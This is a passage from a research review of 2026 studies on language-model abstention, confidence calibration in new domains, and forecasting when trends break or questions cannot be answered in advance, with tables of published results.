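The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training always pushes the model to keep trying. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on math this way, with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction, with *c* = 0.8, cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

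This is a large improvement, but the model was less careful than a reward of 0.8 would suggest. The percentages imply that it attempted at most 27% of the problems and got at least a third of those wrong, whereas a model that tried only when it was over 80% sure would get fewer than a fifth wrong. The formula helps explain the difference. If each attempt at a problem would succeed with probability *q*, and the model can't tell its correct attempts from its wrong ones, it maximizes the formula by trying a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time, or always if that exceeds 1. With *c* = 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, it should still try 22% of the time. The incentive that keeps the model from abstaining on every problem therefore also leads it to attempt hopeless ones some of the time.

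Arora and colleagues then tested the math-trained model on AbstentionBench. Its average F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. That suggests some transfer to other subjects, but F1 can be high even when a model abstains too much. On a dataset where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstained would score 0.667.

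Minesweeper gives better evidence that such training can change what a model does as well as what it says. The player uncovers squares on a grid while trying to avoid hidden mines, and the fallback was to survive without finishing. With *c* = 0.5, the model hit a mine in 6.0% of games and won 77.4%, compared with 17.0% and 67.4% for a model trained only to win. Arora and colleagues think it won more often because learning to play safely kept it in positions from which it could still win. But Minesweeper has fixed rules, and the model practiced on thousands of similar boards, so it could learn how risky each kind of move is.

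### Calibration training in new domains

Another approach is to train a model to give accurate confidence levels and hope that they stay accurate on unfamiliar questions. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these levels with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an error of 20 points.

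Three methods from 2026 get their confidence figures in different ways:

- **Stated confidence.** In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to write down a probability before reasoning and another after answering. The first should match how often the model solves that problem over repeated attempts, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. The results below use the second.
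- **Agreement between answers.** Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sampled two answers to each of many questions and recorded whether they matched. From these records, their method, BASC, learns to predict how consistent the model would be on a new question after seeing only one answer. It needs no answer key.
- **Probabilities of the options.** Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, noticed that calibration is often best early in fine-tuning and then gets worse as the model becomes overconfident. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves an early copy of the model and penalizes the final one for departing too far from the copy's predictions.

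| Method | Change of domain | Error on familiar questions | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B model | Math to graduate-level science | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| CALIBER, 7B model | Math to trivia | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| CALIBER, 7B model | Math to very obscure facts | 2.8 | 29.6 |
| CALIBER, 30B model | Math to graduate-level science | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| CALIBER, 30B model | Math to very obscure facts | 2.2 | 39.9 |
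| BASC | One math dataset to another | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| BASC | One question-answering dataset to another | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| EUA-Cal | Easy school science to harder school science | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| EUA-Cal | Easy school science to common sense | 1.7 | 12.5 |

The table can't show which method is best because the models and datasets differ too much. Within each method, the error nearly always grows in a new domain, by an amount that depends on the domain. CALIBER's larger model was almost as well calibrated on graduate-level science as on math, but it was far too confident on questions about very obscure facts. Both CALIBER models answered only about 5% of those questions correctly. The smaller model's error implies an average stated confidence of roughly 35%, compared with about 84% without calibration training. The method therefore removed much of the overconfidence, but the model's stated confidence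 was still about seven times its accuracy.

In new domains, EUA-Cal's errors were at most about half those of ordinary fine-tuning. BASC's advantage over the model's raw token probabilities varied. Its error was 15.7 points against 29.0 when moving between question-answering datasets and 7.6 against 13.5 across languages, but between math datasets it was only slightly lower, at 9.5 against 10.1. BASC's figures are mathematically guaranteed to match the model's consistency on questions like those it learned from, but Zollo and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold when the questions shift, and warn that a model can be consistently wrong.

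All these tests change the questions but not the correct answers, so good calibration on a new school subject gives little reason to expect a model to notice something like the canal closure.

### How close these questions come to a regime change

Almost every item in these tests is flawed, obscure or out of date, and each of these problems can be fixed. A user can supply the dog's weight, look up the Wikipedia joke or search for recent news. The merchant's question about the first voyage after the closure is clear, but no source has the answer. Neither of UA-Bench's labels for abstaining fits it well. The question isn't faulty, because the ship will either arrive on schedule or not, and calling it beyond the model's ability wrongly suggests that a better model or a search tool could answer it.

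AbstentionBench's questions about events after training come closest to testing a regime change. In one dataset in this group, a question counts as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the models learned it. Discouragingly, models that were more accurate on the dataset's other questions tended to abstain less on these. But training data can't show which answers have changed since it was collected. A model can only estimate how often facts of that kind change, and past changes of office holders or sports champions provide a reference class for that estimate. The missing information is also available to people, for example in today's newspaper.

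Models did best on questions whose answers nobody knows, but this may not show that they recognize deep uncertainty, because such questions are often easy to identify from their wording. One in UA-Bench asks what people who are born deaf hear when they think, and a model could learn to decline questions that sound like this without judging what evidence exists. A question about a ship's chance of arriving on schedule has no such cue, since it sounds like thousands of others that have good answers, and a model can take a number from past voyages.

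## Forecasting experiments in which a trend breaks

An experimenter can show a model the rising part of a series that later falls, ask for a forecast, and check whether the forecast allowed for the fall. A bare list of numbers gives the model few cues. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ran this test on 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that more capable models made worse forecasts when fast growth could suddenly end. That conclusion depends on the scoring method, and a later study with newer models found the opposite in one of the main settings.

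### Scoring one threshold or all of them

Merrill and colleagues asked for five quantiles: p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. A p90 of 200 means the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the outcome will be 200 or less. Straight lines between the five points give an approximate probability for any value in between.

The Brier score needs a yes-or-no question, so the grader has to pick a threshold, such as whether the outcome will exceed 100. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

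CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − I(*z* ≥ *y*))² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most *z*, *y* is the actual outcome, and I(*z* ≥ *y*) is 1 when *z* ≥ *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. *exdqlm* (2026), which describes a statistics package, gives an equivalent formula using quantiles. If *q* is the forecast's quantile at level τ (0.9 for p90), the loss is τ(*y* − *q*) when the outcome is above *q* and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) when it is below. CRPS is twice the average loss over all levels.

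Suppose ships are queuing at the closed canal. The queue has grown from 20 to 40 to 80 in successive weeks, and four more weeks of doubling would bring it to 1,280. Instead the canal partly reopens, and after four weeks 150 ships are waiting. One forecaster had been cautious, while another had followed the trend:

| Quantile | Cautious forecast | Loss | Trend forecast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
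| p10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| p25 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 12.5 |
| p50 | 100 | 25 | 400 | 125 |
| p75 | 130 | 15 | 800 | 162.5 |
| p90 | 200 | 5 | 1,300 | 115 |
| Twice the average loss | | 30 | | 170 |

If the question were only whether more than 100 ships would be waiting, the trend follower would score better. It gave that a 75% chance, for a Brier score of 0.0625, while the cautious forecaster gave it 50%, for a score of 0.25. On CRPS, which these five quantiles approximate, the cautious forecaster does better, scoring 30 against 170. The Brier score at this threshold is the same whether p90 is 200 or 1,300.

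If the queue had reached 1,280, the trend follower would have had the better CRPS too, at 488 against 1,140. If 150 and 1,280 are the only possible outcomes, following the trend gives the better expected CRPS whenever the chance of continued doubling is above about 18%. A bad score after a break therefore doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable when the forecaster made it.

### Forecasting a strategy game

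The first experiment used FreeCiv, a computer game in which several civilizations expand, trade and fight. The computer played every side. Each model read a report on the first 60 turns and then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury 30 to 210 turns ahead. Because the games were new, their outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many public benchmarks. They then computed the rank correlation between capability and accuracy on CRPS across 28 models. A rank correlation is +1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns. The 95% interval for the 210-turn correlation is −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero.

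More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. The type of question doesn't explain the difference. When Merrill and colleagues converted the quantile forecasts for four of the quantities into probabilities for a single threshold, the correlation was +0.50, but it was −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS.

The four quantities that often collapse in the game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) all had negative correlations at the longest horizon. The number of technologies, which can't fall, and the overall score had positive ones. The evidence is strongest for the treasury, which fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. None of the other five correlations was statistically significant by itself.

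Models often failed to allow for these collapses. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) report that at the two longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' stated 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. Misreading the reports probably did not cause this, since the nine models they examined closely made almost no errors on questions about the current turn.

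### Exponential growth and straight lines

The game is too complex to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In each one, daily infections grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts transmission. The models received the first 60 days as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62.

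In series generated for comparison, which grow in a straight line and then crash, the correlation was +0.61. It was +0.70 when the series dropped permanently instead of recovering. A crash alone therefore doesn't make capable models do worse. The size of the possible error matters too, because an exponential forecast can be wrong by far more than a linear one. For example, growth of 10% a day multiplies a number by about 490 million in 210 days.

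In these simulations, the public health measure begins between day 70 and day 149, so the first 60 days of data contain no sign of it. It would be unfair to test whether a model recognizes that particular change, but it is reasonable to test whether the model allows for exponential growth ending at some point, as such growth must in any finite population. However, the models weren't told that the numbers were infections.

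Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, to separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They had each version continue the numbers ten times. The median errors at 210 days on 100 simulated epidemics were:

| Model size | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 |
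| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 |

Post-training made the error at least ten times as large on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, though it barely changed the smaller model's median error. No simulated population exceeded a million, but the larger model's average error after post-training was about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, even after Merrill and colleagues trimmed the most extreme cases.

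The Llama comparison is the best evidence that size and post-training themselves cause the problem, because the four versions differ mainly in those two respects. But its straight-line series had no crash, so the damage could come from either the growth or the break. "Post-training" also covers several kinds of training, which Merrill and colleagues could not separate. The reversal also appeared within single companies. On the four quantities that often collapse in the game, the correlation was −0.80 among ten OpenAI models and −0.82 among five Anthropic models, though the second figure isn't statistically significant. But models from one company can still differ in many ways.

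### Real series, with and without a hint

The reversal also appeared in real data. The models received 60 days of COVID-19 case counts from each of 60 countries. For housing, they received prices in 19 US metropolitan areas up to December 2005 and forecast the next 36 months, a period that included the crash. They also forecast consumer prices one to four years ahead in 12 episodes of hyperinflation.

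Merrill and colleagues tried two kinds of hint. One warned that the current trend might or might not continue. The other identified the data, for example by giving the country and start date for COVID-19. The table gives the correlation between capability and accuracy, and in the last column how much it rose when the prompt identified the data:

| Series | Numbers only | Warning about the trend | Rise when identified |
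|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | −0.54 | −0.60 | +0.88 |
| Housing | −0.67 | −0.26 | +0.86 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | – | +0.24 |

The general warning helped only with housing. Identifying the data made the correlation positive for both COVID-19 and housing. But a model given the country and date may reproduce what happened from its training data, where the pandemic and the 2008 crash are both prominent. The correlation also measures only how models rank against each other. It can rise because the weaker models got worse, so it doesn't show how much a hint improved any model's forecast.

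The measles sample was much larger, with 1,339 state-seasons from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models saw 12 weeks of case counts from the early part of each outbreak. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. Telling the models in one sentence that the numbers tracked a communicable disease moved the twenty-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models that answered reliably, but made little difference 12 weeks ahead.

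Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on recent US data and +0.22 on historical epidemics, though the historical test included only seven models. Merrill and colleagues had specified fast-accelerating growth as the trigger before testing either disease, and they think flu cases don't rise steeply enough to cause a reversal. The result suggests the effect is not a general weakness with disease data.

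### Knowing that a trend could end

Hyperinflation is the most interesting case for recognition because the models had the relevant knowledge, yet identifying the data made no difference to their forecasts. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the country's economy in each of the 12 episodes. The models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo got all 12 right. The two misses were both about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, and in them the models accurately described the boom before the crisis.

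These questions are easier than the forecasts, because a model can have learned that Brazil had hyperinflation in the late 1980s without having learned how far prices would rise before it stopped. The questions also didn't cover how likely the trend was to end. They rule out the explanation that the models had no information about the crisis, but the models may still have lacked information about its course.

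A forecast by Claude Opus 4.6 is more direct evidence. Given Brazilian data from 1985 to 1989, the model wrote, "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty. But following the trend..." Its median forecast was about seven million times the actual outcome. Merrill and colleagues describe the model as recalling the alternative, weighing it and discarding it.

The median alone doesn't prove that Opus discarded the possibility of reform, since a forecaster who gives reform a 40% chance would still put the median on the trend. The 10th percentile (p10) is a better test, because if Opus gave reform more than a 10% chance, p10 should have been close to where prices would have settled after reform. Either way, a user who received only the median wouldn't know that the model had considered a break.

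The sentence may not reflect what produced the forecast, either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential sources from forecasting prompts and found that the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. Probes of the models' internal activity predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. Merrill and colleagues leave the internal causes of the hyperinflation result to a separate paper.

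Part of the cause may be a general tendency to project recent movements forward. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on simulated series in which a shock fades at a known rate. The model overreacted at every rate. When each value was independent of the one before, so that recent values carried no information, the model still overreacted: if it raised its forecast by 1 point, the outcome was on average about 0.46 points below the new forecast. People showed the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the same design.

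According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers had found that telling a model to be rational had little effect on this bias. Training worked better, and after about 30,000 examples with correct forecasts, the overreaction was no longer statistically significant at any of the rates tested. Gao and colleagues also trained the model on stock returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024. Before training, a high return last month raised the model's forecast for the next month. Afterward, it lowered the forecast, in line with a tendency of monthly returns to reverse. Training replaced one regularity with a better one, but the model would still need to detect if the new one stopped holding.

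### Were the capable models really worse?

The capable models failed even though they gave wider ranges than the weaker models did. The correlation between capability and the distance from p10 to p90 was +0.73 in the game at 210 turns and +0.45 for measles at 16 weeks. The upper end of the range rose most.

Raising the upper end mostly improved calibration. On average, only 61% of the game outcomes and 21% of the measles outcomes fell below p90, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90% in both, even though they did worse on CRPS.

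Merrill and colleagues explain this by saying that outcomes usually stay near the median, where a high p90 increases the loss. That doesn't fit measles, where 90% of outcomes at 16 weeks were above the median forecast. The loss at p90 is 0.9 for each measles case by which a forecast is too low and 0.1 for each case by which it is too high. Because 79% of outcomes were above p90, overshoots would account for most of the loss only if they were, on average, more than about 34 times as large as shortfalls.

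Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases on measles at 20 weeks, so some of their forecasts were evidently far too high. Mistral's models, by comparison, averaged roughly 400 at 16 weeks. Merrill and colleagues also computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The reversal must therefore come mainly from values beyond the range of most outcomes. This suggests that a minority of absurdly high forecasts explains the measles result more than any decline in the typical forecast does. Such forecasts are still a serious failure, but a simple check for impossible values could catch many of them.

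Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they picked COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation because the trend had broken, so these tests can't measure how often following a trend is a mistake. They didn't test exponential growth that continues, where the capable models' higher forecasts might have been more accurate. In the measles test, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

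In November, much of the same team published *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), which redesigned the benchmark and tested 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than any in the earlier study. The team replayed each FreeCiv game 1,000 times from the same turn so they could compare forecasts with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single result.

In the November paper, accuracy on numerical questions about the game rose with capability. The correlation was +0.59, and it was positive at every horizon up to 150 turns. In the earlier study, the correlation was already −0.36 at 150 turns, so the shorter horizon doesn't explain the difference. The reason is unclear because the models, games, questions and scoring all differed, and the November paper doesn't cite the earlier one. But the claim that more capable models forecast this game worse at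 long range no longer looks general.

The models still forecast poorly. On average, 56% of game outcomes at 150 turns exceeded p75, when at most 25% should have. In the same measles data, 82% of outcomes at twenty weeks exceeded it, and Lee and colleagues describe the models' error as setting upper quantiles too low. They also call the measles test selected, because its starting points were chosen using the complete season, so that they fell before the peaks of large outbreaks. In a smaller matched sample, labeling the data raised the share of outcomes above p75 from 86% to 92%. The label may have prevented some extreme overestimates while making the usual underestimates more common, which would explain how it could improve CRPS.

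Lee and colleagues also forecast the game with a simple reference-class rule, which added the changes seen in the other games to the current value. Excluding the error that chance made unavoidable, the rule's error was about a sixth of the best model's. Most quantities grow strongly after turn 60, which is obvious from other games but not from the report on one game. The models were not given those other games, so the comparison shows how much a suitable reference class helped, not that the models ignored available evidence.

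### Changes that the prompt reveals

Models do better when the prompt describes the change. Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics in regions of 5,000 people and gave the models the disease's parameters and the first 20 days of infections. They then told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked for the number of new infections by day 40 or 60.

All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that was based on the other regions and ignored the vaccine. More capable models were more accurate, with a correlation of +0.67. The correlation was +0.75 even without a vaccine, but −0.62 for unlabeled epidemics in the earlier study. Knowing that the numbers describe a disease in a small population probably helps, though these forecasts also covered a much shorter period. Only 7 of the 24 models beat the textbook equations for an epidemic without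 a vaccine, which used only the information in the prompt.

Lee and colleagues also tested how models revise their forecasts. After each model gave a probability for an event in FreeCiv, the researchers told it a true fact about a later part of the game and asked again. When the fact changed the event's true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time.

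Models were much worse at judging how far to revise their forecasts. Across all 400 combinations of question and fact, they revised by an average of 17 points, while the true probability changed by an average of 7. Accuracy hardly changed overall. Models did especially badly when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question.

As a control, Lee and colleagues asked the models some questions again after telling them there was no new information. Forecasts moved by 2.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 when the models were given a new fact about the same questions. The more capable models changed their forecasts least, and GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same answer 96% of the time. The models were responding to the facts, so their difficulty is in working out what a fact implies.

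Examples in the prompt can also help a model adapt. Asaad, Hamidi and Bereyhi (2026), in *Regime-Aware Financial Volatility Forecasting via In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o mini seven days of market data and asked for the next day's volatility, which they measured as the square of the daily return. They counted a day as turbulent if its volatility was above a threshold that 20% of days in the training period had exceeded. In some tests, the prompt included five earlier cases with near-correct forecasts. Average errors, in units of 0.0001, were:

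| Method | S&P 500, calm | S&P 500, turbulent | Euro–dollar, calm | Euro–dollar, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, a standard statistical model | 0.25 | 4.85 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| GJR-GARCH, another standard model | 0.72 | 3.76 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 0.87 | 5.09 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini, random examples | 0.65 | 3.12 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini, examples matched to the regime | 0.65 | 2.73 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

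Without examples, the language model reacted too little to sudden rises in volatility. Random examples brought most of the improvement on the S&P 500, and matching them to current conditions reduced the error on turbulent days by another 12%. Sorting days by what happened next favors methods that tend to guess high on the turbulent days, but the matched examples didn't increase the error on calm days, so they did more than raise every forecast. Over all days, the language model's error was only slightly lower than that of HAR, the best standard model (1.14 compared with 1.17).

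The experiment used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. It tested adaptation between known regimes, since turbulence recurs and has hundreds of past examples. A separate rule, not the model, identified the regime by comparing the average volatility of the last three days with a fixed threshold, then chose the mix of examples accordingly.

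## Experiments with questions that cannot be answered in advance

The models in the trend experiments had to give a forecast. Two studies from 2026 instead let models say that nobody can know the answer, and counted how often they did. The first asked mainly about market prices, and the second about events and choices that its author considered Knightian.

### Answer, search or decline

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) had twelve models play an analyst's assistant. A client asks whether a stock will close higher ten trading days from now. The model can answer with a probability, search the web, or tell the client that the outcome is genuinely unpredictable. In the prompt, Aggarwal tells the model that a search can't return anything about events that haven't happened. Aggarwal treats declining as correct and calls any answer a commitment. All 40 cases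 date from after the models' training, and the price rose in half of them.

With only the question, the models committed 6.5% of the time. Adding the current price and the price ten days earlier raised this to 14.8%, and a full panel of indicators, such as moving averages, volatility and trading volume, raised it to 54.0%. When the panel came from a different asset, the rate was 3.5%, so the models weren't responding to just any block of figures.

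A second experiment, on 24 events, tested whether the figures had to be true to raise the commitment rate. The models committed 24.5% of the time at baseline, 37.6% with a real panel, and 36.8% when every price and indicator came from another date in the same asset's history. The false figures were consistent with each other, so the models had no way to detect the switch. Aggarwal describes the baseline as having no panel, but according to the paper's methods section, it included a short one with prices and two indicators.

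Aggarwal concludes that models respond to the authority of the display rather than to information. The experiment shows that the models weren't using a real predictive signal in the panel, but it can't distinguish a response to professional presentation from a mistaken belief that such indicators predict prices. A model that relied too heavily on moving averages would treat a plausible invented average the same way as a real one.

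The averages also hide large differences between models. In the table below, the first three columns give commitment rates from the second experiment, where the "invented" panel had true prices but false indicators. The last column comes from another experiment on cryptocurrency prices, sports matches and rain ten days ahead.

| Model | Short panel | Full panel | Invented indicators | Crypto, sports and rain |
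|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

Only the three Claude models responded strongly to the longer panel. Three of the other models nearly always committed, four never did, and two responded weakly. The rates also varied between experiments. Opus never committed with a short panel in one experiment but committed 86.1% of the time in the other, where the panels were about the same size. Aggarwal attributes such reversals to the experiments' different cases, which would mean that no single rate describes a model.

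Aggarwal acknowledges that rain is a doubtful test. The panel included a probability from weather models, which have some skill ten days ahead, so a language model that repeated the panel's 24% may have given the best available answer. The scoring still counted that as committing to an answer on an unknowable question.

As a control, the same models answered questions whose answers were in the panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. They declined none of the 864 questions and made one mistake in 859 answers. They could evidently read the panels, and the models that declined price questions weren't declining every question.

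### Asking first whether the question is knowable

The stated probabilities changed much less than how often the models chose to answer. Their average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 points with no data to 7.7 with the full panel. These averages may not be comparable, because the prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to answer. The first average probably covers about 31 responses, and the second about 257.

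Aggarwal then added a paragraph telling the models to classify how knowable the answer was before acting. With the full panel, they called the uncertainty irreducible 90% of the time. In the no-data and full-panel conditions combined, they committed to an answer on only 0.4% of the questions they had labeled that way. Commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, which implies that they still answered nearly all the questions they had labeled differently. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered commitment only to 47.6%.

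Aggarwal thinks the models can recognize that a question is unknowable but don't use this judgment when deciding whether to answer. However, the added paragraph may have suggested the judgment to them. In pilot runs, Aggarwal found that mentioning a coin flip or offering an option labeled "unknowable" made the models less likely to commit to an answer, so he left such wording out of the main prompt. Asking whether the question is knowable could have the same effect.

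Other studies disagree about how general such a gap is. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found inconsistencies between models' beliefs and actions that neither capability nor calibration fully explained. Gemini 2.5 Pro, though well calibrated, was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2026) reports that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, which were too high. If the high estimates were the only problem, better estimates would improve the decisions without separate training in when to act.

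### A price move as a coin toss

A more basic objection is that these questions don't involve deep uncertainty. Whether a stock will rise over the next two weeks is close to a coin toss, and people know this from long records of prices. *The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026) examined 8,403 daily observations of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and found that one day's direction continued into the next 49.6% of the time. Aggarwal asked about longer periods, but the same records cover those too, so there is a large reference class that gives a probability of about 50%. Aggarwal calls the questions aleatoric and doesn't claim that they are Knightian.

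For a question like this, "about 50%" is a complete answer and tells a client much the same thing as "unpredictable", but the main measure counts it as a failure. The commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5% if only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% are counted, so about six in seven commitments were forecasts between 35% and 65%.

The forecasts did worse than saying 50% every time, with an average Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. When models put the chance of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. But the models mostly predicted that recent price movements would continue, and they agreed with each other 90% of the time, so their 257 forecasts about 40 cases are much weaker evidence than 257 independent ones. The result could arise simply because prices happened to reverse during the period tested.

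The experiment tests whether models recognize chance amid irrelevant detail. That is worth knowing, but a model can decline to predict any coin toss and still not recognize when an old record has stopped applying. A confidence threshold has the same limitation.

### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 540 synthetic cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases came with a detailed but useless panel. Each of these had a matching case whose panel settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

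On the original 40 market cases, the trained model never committed to an answer, whatever data it saw, and it still answered all the answerable questions. With only 40 cases, the true commitment rate could be as high as about 9%. On other subjects, Aggarwal measured the share of unknowable questions declined minus the share of answerable questions declined. Across six training runs, the difference ranged from 62 to 100 percentage points on cryptocurrencies, 83 to 100 on sports and 75 to 100 on weather.

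A model could have scored perfectly on those tests by refusing to discuss the future, because every unknowable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did. To check for this, Aggarwal wrote 240 new questions, including 48 about the future that had definite answers, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. The trained model declined none of these 48, but it declined all 54 questions about the present that depended on something hidden, such as a die already rolled and covered. It may still have relied on words like "fair" and "hidden", though the market questions contained no such words.

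The training often failed when the required answer format left no room for reasoning. In the main run, the difference in decline rates fell to 54 points on cryptocurrencies, 4 on sports and −8 on weather. Accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from at least 89% to between 46% and 78% across eleven trained versions. Most versions searched the web instead of declining, which was useless but harmless. A variant trained on 516 cases was worse. In one of its four runs, it committed to an answer on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions, with probabilities an average of 18.5 points from 50%.

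The training data have another drawback for recognizing deep uncertainty. They teach the model to decline questions about coin tosses too, and the only probabilities they contain are 10% and 90%. The model learns to respond the same way to known odds and to a die under a cup, whose result someone could look at. Aggarwal acknowledges that fixed confidence values destroy a model's ability to express calibrated uncertainty.

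### Items meant to have no base rate

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, set out to test Knightian uncertainty itself. The study starts from a theory that an agent unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few good pieces of it. If so, longer reasoning should hurt on Knightian questions and not on ordinary ones. Bogdan designed 79 items of four kinds: forecasts of events without precedent, scenarios built on invented terms, moral dilemmas, and strategic choices against unknown opponents. Each had to meet three criteria:

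- **No base rate.** A panel of experts could not construct one that they could defend.
- **No shared answer.** Four models answered each multiple-choice item five times. An item failed if a single substantive answer made up 80% or more of the responses. It passed if the answers varied more than that, or if at least 80% of them were "cannot be determined" or an equivalent.
- **Little training data.** The item had to be new or rare. For invented terms, Bogdan checked this by searching the web.

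The second criterion eliminated several questions because the models converged on a popular answer. When asked about a race between biomedical technologies, they chose mRNA cancer treatments 82% of the time. Bogdan replaced this with a question about which class of assets would be first to lose more than half its value by 2030, and 94% of the answers were commercial real estate. Bogdan thinks the models repeated the dominant story in their training data in both cases. The question that passed was which two powers will sign the first binding treaty on AI safety. The most common answer, the United States and the European Union, made up 64% of responses.

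Some rejections were clearly right. For example, one item about an invented kind of number turned out to be solvable, and every model solved it. But the biomedical and asset questions may have been the most useful items for testing whether models notice that a forecast has no basis. A confident answer borrowed from popular commentary is the failure such a test should catch, and agreement among models doesn't show that a base rate exists.

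The criterion is also partly circular, because an item qualifies if models respond that the answer cannot be determined, and models are then graded on giving that response. Two of the four screening models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, were among the seven that Bogdan later tested.

### Grading answers that have no known truth

The original plan was for three experts to rate how coherent each answer was. Bogdan postponed that and ran only 31 items that a computer could grade: 20 forecasts, nine invented scenarios and two strategic choices. Each offered "cannot be determined" as an option, and the grading counted this as correct and everything else as wrong. Another 14 items, on arithmetic and simple probability, served as controls. Each model answered every item five times under each of five instructions:

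| Instruction | "Cannot be determined" on the 31 items |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a limit | 62.1% |

Models scored 12.7 points lower across the four reasoning conditions than when they answered immediately. After allowing for differences between models and items, Bogdan estimates the drop at 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Accuracy on the controls fell by only 1.7 points. Most of the drop came with the first few steps, and going from three steps to fifteen lowered scores by only about two more points, so the drop has more to do with whether a model reasons than with how long it reasons.

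The drop was clear in three Qwen models. It was smaller in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, whose intervals included zero. Phi-3.5, a small model, did better with reasoning. When Bogdan let the effect vary from item to item, the probability that it was in the predicted direction fell to 93.5%, just below the study's threshold of 95%. None of the seven models was a specialized reasoning model.

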